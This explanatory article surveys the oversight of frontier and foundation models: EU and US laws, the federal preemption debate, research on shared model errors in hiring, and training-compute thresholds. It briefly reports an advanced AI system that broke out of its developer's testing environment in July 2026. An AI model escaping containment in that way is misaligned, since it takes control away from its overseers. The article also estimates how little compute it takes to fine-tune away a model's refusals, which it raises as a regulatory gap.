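# Oversight of Frontier and Foundation Models: Definitions, Monitoring, Incident Reporting and Response

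## Developers, deployers and the laws now in force

Oversight of frontier and foundation models is the law and practice that governments, and the outside experts they rely on, use to monitor the companies that build the most general AI models. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, usually text, images and computer code, that can do many different jobs. The same model may draft letters, write software and rank job applications, and thousands of products can run on it at once. Older AI rules mostly address the business that uses such a product. Since 2025, newer laws have addressed the company that trains the model, called the developer or, in Europe, the provider.

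### Foundation, general-purpose and frontier models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 paper by researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for models that other people build on. "Frontier AI" entered policy debate in 2023, the year of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

Lawmakers have since turned both words into legal tests. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill still before Congress, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A program that only reads chest X-rays would not qualify, however large it is. The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing and adds that others can integrate the model into their own systems.

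A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the limit of current capability. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so most of these laws use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The American laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25.

Lawyers also distinguish the model from the system around it. Physically, a model is a very large file of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how an input becomes an output. A system is the model plus everything that makes it usable, such as a chat window, a search tool or a link to a company's records. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models.

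### From the training run to the job applicant

Suppose a trained model passes through several contracts before it is used to rank applicants for a warehouse job. At each step, a different party knows something useful and can act on it.

The developer has the model's training data, computation records, safety test results and weights, so it knows more about the model than anyone else. At first, though, it knows very little about how people will use the model. It can retrain the model, teach it to refuse certain requests, or decide not to release it. Its staff may use the model before any customer does.

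Most business customers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which their software sends a request to the developer's servers and receives an answer. The model's weights stay on those servers. The developer knows which account sent the request and can screen the text, subject to its privacy commitments to customers. It can block a request, limit or close an account, or replace a faulty model with a corrected one. But it cannot see what happens to an answer after sending it. A request to summarise a CV looks the same whether a recruiter reads the summary or a program uses it to reject the applicant.

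Some firms buy access from a cloud company instead, through services such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure. The cloud company then has the customer's name, billing record and logs, and can cut off the customer's access. Its contract with the developer determines how much of this the developer learns.

In this example, the cloud customer is a software firm that makes recruitment tools. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps old applications with recruiters' scores attached. This makes the firm a downstream modifier. The firm picks the examples and knows what it wants from them. Further training can weaken the refusals that the developer built in, sometimes unintentionally, so it matters that whoever runs the fine-tuning service can inspect the examples and test the result.

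The firm then builds the product by writing standing instructions for the model, connecting it to a database of applicants and designing the screen that shows the ranked names. It knows what the tool is for and can see how recruiters use it. If the rankings look wrong, the firm can rewrite the instructions or add a check, but it cannot repair the original model and may know little about how the developer tested it.

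The employer that buys the tool is the deployer. It knows who applied, who was ranked low and who was hired. It also decides whether a person reviews the ranking, and it can switch the tool off. Its recruiters are the end users. The applicant is affected most by the outcome but may know only that they didn't get an interview.

EU law and the FRONTIER Act use "deploy" differently. In EU law, the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, which here is the employer. In the FRONTIER Act, to deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The developer therefore deploys the model when it opens the API, and the employer does not deploy it by using the tool. The Act's definition also excludes giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it.

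### Open weights

Everything in that chain after training depends on the developer keeping the weights to itself, but some developers publish them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the open-weight model, run it and fine-tune it, and the developer has no user accounts to close or logs to read. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but no one can recall the existing copies, and people who prefer the old version will keep it.

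Some control over open-weight models is still possible. The developer decides whether to publish the weights and under what licence. A website that hosts them can take them down, which slows new downloads, and a cloud company can refuse to run the model for a particular customer. Publishing the weights also helps oversight, because independent researchers can examine them without the developer's permission.

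The laws treat open release differently. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", provided that the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model no later than the release, which is the last point at which it can still choose to withhold the weights.

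### Rules for the deployer and rules for the model

A deployer-level rule applies to a particular use of AI. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to have the tool independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies regardless of which model the tool uses. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also put duties on deployers. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement built around notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

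A model-level rule applies to the developer, however customers use the model. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. This duty is the same whether a model ranks warehouse workers or helps design proteins. An employer that uses the model in a hiring tool has no duties under SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would use this distinction to divide federal from state power. As introduced, the bill would preempt (override) state law by barring states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their rules for deployers and users, along with generally applicable law, protections for minors and rules on their own purchasing. A hiring law such as New York City's would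 therefore not be preempted. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the preemption clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The line would be harder to draw in court than it is in the summary. A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the result both changes a model and supplies a use, and Broadband Breakfast raises the question of whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law would hold if judges read "developer" broadly.

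### The instruments and their dates

Six instruments matter most for frontier oversight in Europe and the United States. The American ones are similar, partly because the same companies helped draft them. The journalist Rebecca Kern said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has used the term "reverse federalism" for the approach of setting a national standard through aligned state laws before Congress sets one.

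| Instrument | Covers | Status and dates | Receiving authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models on the EU market, with added duties for systemic risk | Law. Duties: since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement: since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign | Voluntary, published July 2025. Enforcement: none of its own; the Commission enforces the Act | The AI Office |
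| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Law. Duties and enforcement: since 1 January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Law. Main duties and enforcement: from 1 January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Law. Duties: yearly independent audits begin in 2028 | Illinois state authorities |
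| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Bill. Duties: most would begin a year after enactment, incident reports once a federal channel exists (due within 180 days). Enforcement: as each duty begins | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

Even the lowest tier of the federal bill covers only developers above the compute threshold, so a company that only uses someone else's model is in none of the tiers. This does not match the description in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill places its lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' AI tools.

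President Trump's administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without new legislation from Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the suits against it, so the administration's theory remains largely untested.

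### The federal bill after the midterms

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released on 4 June 2026. They later split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, and they introduced the frontier bill on 23 July. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

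In September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December. There was no sign of either by 4 December. Reports from late November and early December describe the bill as under revision and mention no hearing. The press might have missed a quiet committee session, but it would have reported a vote of the whole House. Congress returned from Thanksgiving for a final work period of three weeks, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

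Obernolte still hopes to pass the summer's AI bill before then, according to a 24 November report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The report describes a bill that includes a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year, which matches the wider package more closely than the FRONTIER Act.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump can still veto bills. In its survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats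 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

So far the elections have changed the bargaining more than the law, and the change shows in the debate over preemption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes either, and Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Trahan may go ahead without him. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, also favors a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.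 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling and is drafting a testing and auditing bill with its own floor.

Under the July text, a developer would have to follow one set of American rules on catastrophic risk. Under a federal floor, it would have to follow the federal rules and every state law that goes further, which is close to what the industry wanted preemption to prevent. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective, and that can be hard. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than Congress does, but for a shorter list of incidents.

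## Why regulate the model as well as its uses

The argument over whether Congress or the states should make rules for developers assumes that developers need rules of their own. An employer already answers for discrimination in hiring, and a hospital for negligent treatment, whatever software they use. The case for adding duties on the company that trained the model rests on four premises:

1. One model serves many uses, so one fault can repeat across all of them.
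2. Deployers can neither see inside the model nor repair it.
3. Some harms involve no deployer at all.
4. The developer can act at a cost proportionate to the risk.

None of these holds without qualification, and most of the research concerns shared faults.

### One fault in many products

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the worry about shared faults in 2021. They called it algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone using the rule makes the same mistakes.

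Average accuracy does not show whether different companies' errors fall on the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two candidates, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different pair, every candidate still gets at least two offers.

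*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their error rates. In the example, the expected share is 0.8% of candidates (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and the actual share is 20%, so the ratio is 25. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than they would be if the systems failed independently. The researchers also tested whether shared components raise the ratio. Shared training data reliably did, but to their surprise a shared foundation model did not always do so, which means that products built on the same model do not necessarily share a fault. Much depended on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. Training only a small new layer on top of it led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning the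 model itself.

Separately built products can also fail on the same inputs. Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three for each task, on eleven datasets. On one speech dataset, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Later upgrades did little to reduce these shared failures. When one system improved, on average only 10% of its gains were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on.

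The main evidence that large language models share errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since good models will often agree on the right answer. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from unrelated companies. An employer that switches to a rival developer may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

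Researchers dispute how much of this agreement is monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards, allowing for some questions being harder, and some wrong answers more tempting, than others. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. The paper does not conclude that the models are independent, because in a sample of very similar models a shared weakness looks just like a hard question. Among the more varied Hugging Face models, clusters remained that seemed to reflect who had built the models. Regulators should care which explanation is right, even if people harmed by a shared error may not, because changing how one developer trains its models will not make a hard question easier.

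Some shared faults start with the developer. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from ten companies, each before and after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations, whose names and graduation dates signalled race, sex and age. After post-training, the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten. The study traced the age bias in the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, to the stage at which the developer trains the model on example answers. That stage also did the most to improve how well the models matched skills to jobs, so part of the increased agreement between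 models reflects better judgement.

The best field data concern an older technology, hiring classifiers built without foundation models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4 million applications to 156 employers that screened candidates through one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The vendor scored candidates on online games. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would produce. An applicant would have to apply 25 times to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 times if the decisions were independent.

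However, a screening tool that leads every firm to reject the same applicants need not raise total unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a firm whose first choice goes elsewhere hires the next person on its list. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, with twenty firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, against roughly 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. But when each firm had one post to fill and each applicant could accept only one offer, those who found work got jobs they liked better if the firms shared a model.

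That answer works for hiring because jobs are scarce and one applicant's loss is another's gain. It does not apply when a model gives the same wrong drug dose in a thousand clinics, because nobody gains. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove. If so, that is a reason to inspect the algorithm where it is developed.

### What a deployer can still do

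Deployers can still find and work around some of a model's faults. An employer can test a model on its own past cases before buying. It can also change the instructions, add human review, filter inputs and outputs, and supply documents for the model to answer from. Software that strips graduation dates from CVs might remove much of the age bias that Bone and colleagues found. But this would help only an employer that had thought to test for age bias, and every other customer would still have the fault.

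Taking the majority answer from several models is a common safeguard, but it works less well when the models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting could not identify which one. Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it also made.

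The developer is better placed than others to find a model's faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, says that frontier developers "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Yet even the developer cannot simply find a fault by inspecting the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned in 2021 that the weaknesses of such models are hard to predict, understand and address. It still concluded that their developers bear greater responsibilities of care than ordinary model developers, because their choices affect so many people.

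Some faults show up only in use. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers pooled all applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. A gap prompts scrutiny under those guidelines when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. When Bommasani and colleagues checked the pymetrics data one position at a time, 10.6% of positions failed that test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to positions with such a gap. An audit of the vendor's overall record would have missed this, but no single employer could have discovered that the same people were being turned down everywhere.

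### The case for regulating only uses

People who want to regulate only uses point out that harm depends on context. The California report, which does not share their conclusion, illustrates this by distinguishing the safety of a knife from the safety of a knife on a playground. Often only the organisation using the model knows the context, such as whether the CV summary will decide the outcome of an application.

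Existing law also defines harm by setting. The four-fifths guideline applies to a particular job, and an investigator can apply it without knowing how the model was trained. A medicines regulator knows which dosing errors kill people. An agency for models would have to anticipate every use or write duties so general that they burdened a poetry generator as much as a diagnostic tool. Newsom raised a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the more demanding forerunner of SB 53, because it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment. The 2022 finding that adaptation changes how far failures coincide also supports the case for regulating uses rather than models, since adaptation usually happens downstream.

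This is a strong case for harms inside a regulated sector, but it weakens when the same fault crosses sectors. An employment regulator can stop an employer from using a biased tool, but it may have no power to make the developer correct the model, and a bank's loan software may have the same defect. Sector regulators would also do better with information that only the developer holds. The California report accepts that existing agencies could deal with many of the problems that an incident-reporting system uncovers, perhaps without new powers, but the agencies would still need someone to send them the reports.

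Most of the evidence on shared faults concerns discrimination and ordinary error, while the American frontier laws deal with catastrophe. The think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that all current U.S. state frontier bills set high thresholds of deaths or economic damage, whereas the EU's rules also cover violations of rights. The hiring studies therefore support the European approach more directly than they support SB 53.

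### Harms without a deployer, and the liability alternative

Rules on use help least when there is no business user to regulate. A thief who copies a model's weights will not follow a deployer's code of conduct. When someone asks the developer's own chatbot for help with a pathogen, no other business is involved. The system that broke out of its developer's testing environment in July 2026 had no deployer either.

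These cases don't by themselves prove the need for a new statute, because the courts could deal with them. A victim might sue a developer that guarded its model's weights carelessly. Liability has the advantage that legislators don't have to guess which precautions will matter. Careful companies also pay little, and the threat of damages gives every company a reason to look for risks that no rule mentions.

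The California report objects that litigation is "inherently reactive and piecemeal". It cites the Morris worm of 1988, which a Cornell graduate student wrote to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the security weaknesses that the worm had exploited remained. The report also cites tobacco as a warning. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the manufacturers did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998.

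The tobacco lawsuits eventually forced companies to release their documents and pay a great deal of money, which shows that liability can work, but slowly. However, a victim has to know whom to sue and what went wrong, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Disclosure duties would help with the lack of information by giving courts a record of what the developer knew. The report argues that companies with good, independently verified practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits.

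### Cost, open models and incumbents

It is harder to judge whether developers can act at a proportionate cost, because most of the evidence is indirect. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The American proposals that became law were the modest ones, which resembled what large companies already did. These laws probably add little cost for those companies, but their passage shows what was politically acceptable more than what is proportionate to the risk.

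According to a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), *SB 53 (Wiener)*, SB 1047 would have required much more: safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down, and safeguards subject to outside audit. A shutdown duty would amount to a ban on publishing open models, since nobody can recall the copies. The committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 dropped the idea and called only for developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model still under their control.

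Upstream duties may also favour incumbents, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over far more revenue than a start-up can. Legislators therefore exempted smaller firms. The committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million, and the enacted law set it at $500 million for most duties. But the California report observes that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so an exempt firm may eventually train a dangerous model. The July 2025 draft would have required the state's attorney general to bring the legislature a plan if that risk became substantial. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill.

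### Legislating before the evidence is in

Critics also say there is too little evidence of catastrophic risk to justify any of these duties. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but that a solution should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their California report in June 2025.

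The report borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rules made early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if lawmakers wait and capabilities then jump, it may be too late to reduce the harm. The report proposes accepting more kinds of evidence and favoring rules that produce more of it. For example, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm, and ExxonMobil's own researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Disclosure, outside testing and incident reports would show whether the worry about AI is justified. The report adds that opportunities to act can pass, as when early internet designs locked in security flaws that were costly to fix later.

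It also advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. This test can count against regulation as well as for it. The historical examples of tobacco, oil and internet security are more one-sided, because the early warnings proved right in all three. Examples of false alarms would support a different conclusion, and the paper cautions that AI may not follow the same path. Its reasoning makes a good case for duties to disclose and report, which would mostly add paperwork if the warnings proved wrong, but a much weaker case for banning a model's release.

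Events have since shifted some sceptics' views. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored pre-release government review of the most capable models, after a year of opposing such rules. The order that followed in June made participation voluntary.

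### Building and using in the preemption dispute

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act was narrower. As Saxena describes it, Title I would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how AI is used and apply their general laws, as under the FRONTIER Act.

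There is a sensible argument for dividing power this way. A company trains a model once for the whole country and cannot easily make a separate one for California, while a hiring decision happens in a particular place under local law. CSIS sees value in state rules on development too, as trials Congress can learn from. A freeze would end those trials for at least three years.

Preempting state rules on development also differs from regulating only uses, because the draft's sponsors wanted federal duties on frontier developers to replace the state ones. But those duties are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed the freeze without that bill, the United States could have binding rules on use and almost none on development, without having decided that this was the better policy.

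The age bias that Bone and colleagues found illustrates the line. A state could still enforce its age discrimination law against an employer that used the model. But a state law requiring the developer to test for that bias before release would probably be preempted, even though the bias arose in the developer's own training. Of the two California laws that Trahan's office named as targets, AB 2013 is plainly about building, since it makes developers publish summaries of their training data. SB 942 is a less clear case because it deals with watermarks, which identify content as AI-made. A company has to build the watermark into its system, but the mark appears only when somebody uses the system. Trahan's office said the preemption would reach parts of SB 942.

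## Defining a frontier model by training compute

A law that puts duties on developers needs a test of which models it covers, and the test is most useful if a company can apply it before spending money on training. Training compute, the proxy in both the European and the American laws, meets this need because developers budget it before training starts, while they can test what the model does only afterwards. Compute has also tracked capability fairly well, and researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also point to practical advantages. A cloud company can check how much hardware a training run used without seeing the developer's secrets, and a high threshold mostly affects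 companies that can afford such runs. They consider compute the best proxy available before release, but concede that the relationship between capability and risk is still poorly understood.

### Estimating the number

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

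Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but about a third of the American threshold for a frontier model. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size. Austria's regulator RTR puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

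Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, would need only 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds despite being larger than the 400-billion-parameter model.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at half that speed, would take about 84 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

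The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when it had used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both kinds of estimate, since a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

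### The 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 lines

The lowest threshold, 10^23 operations, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably is if its training compute exceeds this threshold and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. The Commission examined eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

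The threshold of 10^23 operations is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10^24 operations to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

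The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their largest training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. The notice may therefore be due before the model exists. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally be sure enough of the total roughly one to three weeks before the final run starts.

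A developer can try to rebut the presumption by sending evidence with its notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The model's safeguards will not rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, which implies that the risk exists. A developer that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

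The American threshold is more rigid. California defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, regardless of how well it performs. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins training a model above that threshold.

Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed either threshold, because most developers of proprietary models do not publish the necessary figures. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, reported in April 2026 that the database of the research group Epoch AI listed 12 notable models above 10^25. In May, citing another outlet's report, the site put Epoch's count at more than 30. The April figure may cover only a selection of models, so the total did not necessarily more than double in a month. No reliable public count exists for models above 10^26.

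The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is growing. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest models would move from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half.

### What goes into the total

The main training run accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a modern model. The developer may also use compute to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, and then to fine-tune the new model and train it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Two companies with identical models could report different totals if they could choose which of these steps to count.

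The European Commission's general rule for the systemic-risk threshold is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and the earlier training of any existing weights that the developer builds into the new model, for example by merging two models. If the developer generates synthetic data and keeps it private, it must also count the compute used to generate that data, including any it discards, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

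The guidelines exclude compute used only to test the model, compute for experiments that served only to inform staff, and compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They also exclude compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public material. A company could therefore lower its reported total by publishing synthetic data it has just generated, but its competitors would then get the data for free, which should discourage the practice.

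The definition in California's SB 53 is much shorter. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes. It has no specific rule on synthetic data, so a developer close to 10^26 operations has to decide for itself whether generating the data was part of training the model.

### Downstream modifiers and the one-third rule

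A firm that fine-tunes another company's model could, in principle, have the same duties as the company that trained it. The Commission wanted to spare most such firms these duties. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson says that many European businesses modify existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

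Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The numerical indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Because compute is proportional to the amount of training data, the firm would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

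If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Oddly, this means a firm that knows how much compute went into the 400-billion-parameter model can use up to 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify it, while a competitor that cannot estimate the figure is limited to little more than a quarter of that.

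A firm that exceeds the one-third compute threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself. Its duties on documentation, copyright and training data cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. Suppose someone fine-tunes the same model to answer requests it would normally refuse, using 10,000 sample answers of 500 tokens each, and trains on them three times. That makes 15 million tokens and 3.6 × 10^19 operations, a millionth of the original compute and more than 300,000 times below the one-third line. So little compute is enough because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model, and fine-tuning has to change only how the model responds to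 requests.

The Commission could still decide that such a fine-tune changes the systemic risk significantly, since the one-third figure is only an indicator and the guidelines call for case-by-case judgement. But a firm that relied on the figure would conclude that it had no duties. The Commission puts duties on large modifiers partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes its weights should have to consider the removal of safeguards in its own risk assessment, because it can easily foresee that someone will remove them.

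The Joint Research Centre (2025) published six external studies on general-purpose models, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Another of the six proposes judging whether a modified model counts as new by how much its behaviour has changed. This approach works better than counting computing operations when a model's safeguards have been removed, though someone would have to test the modified model first.

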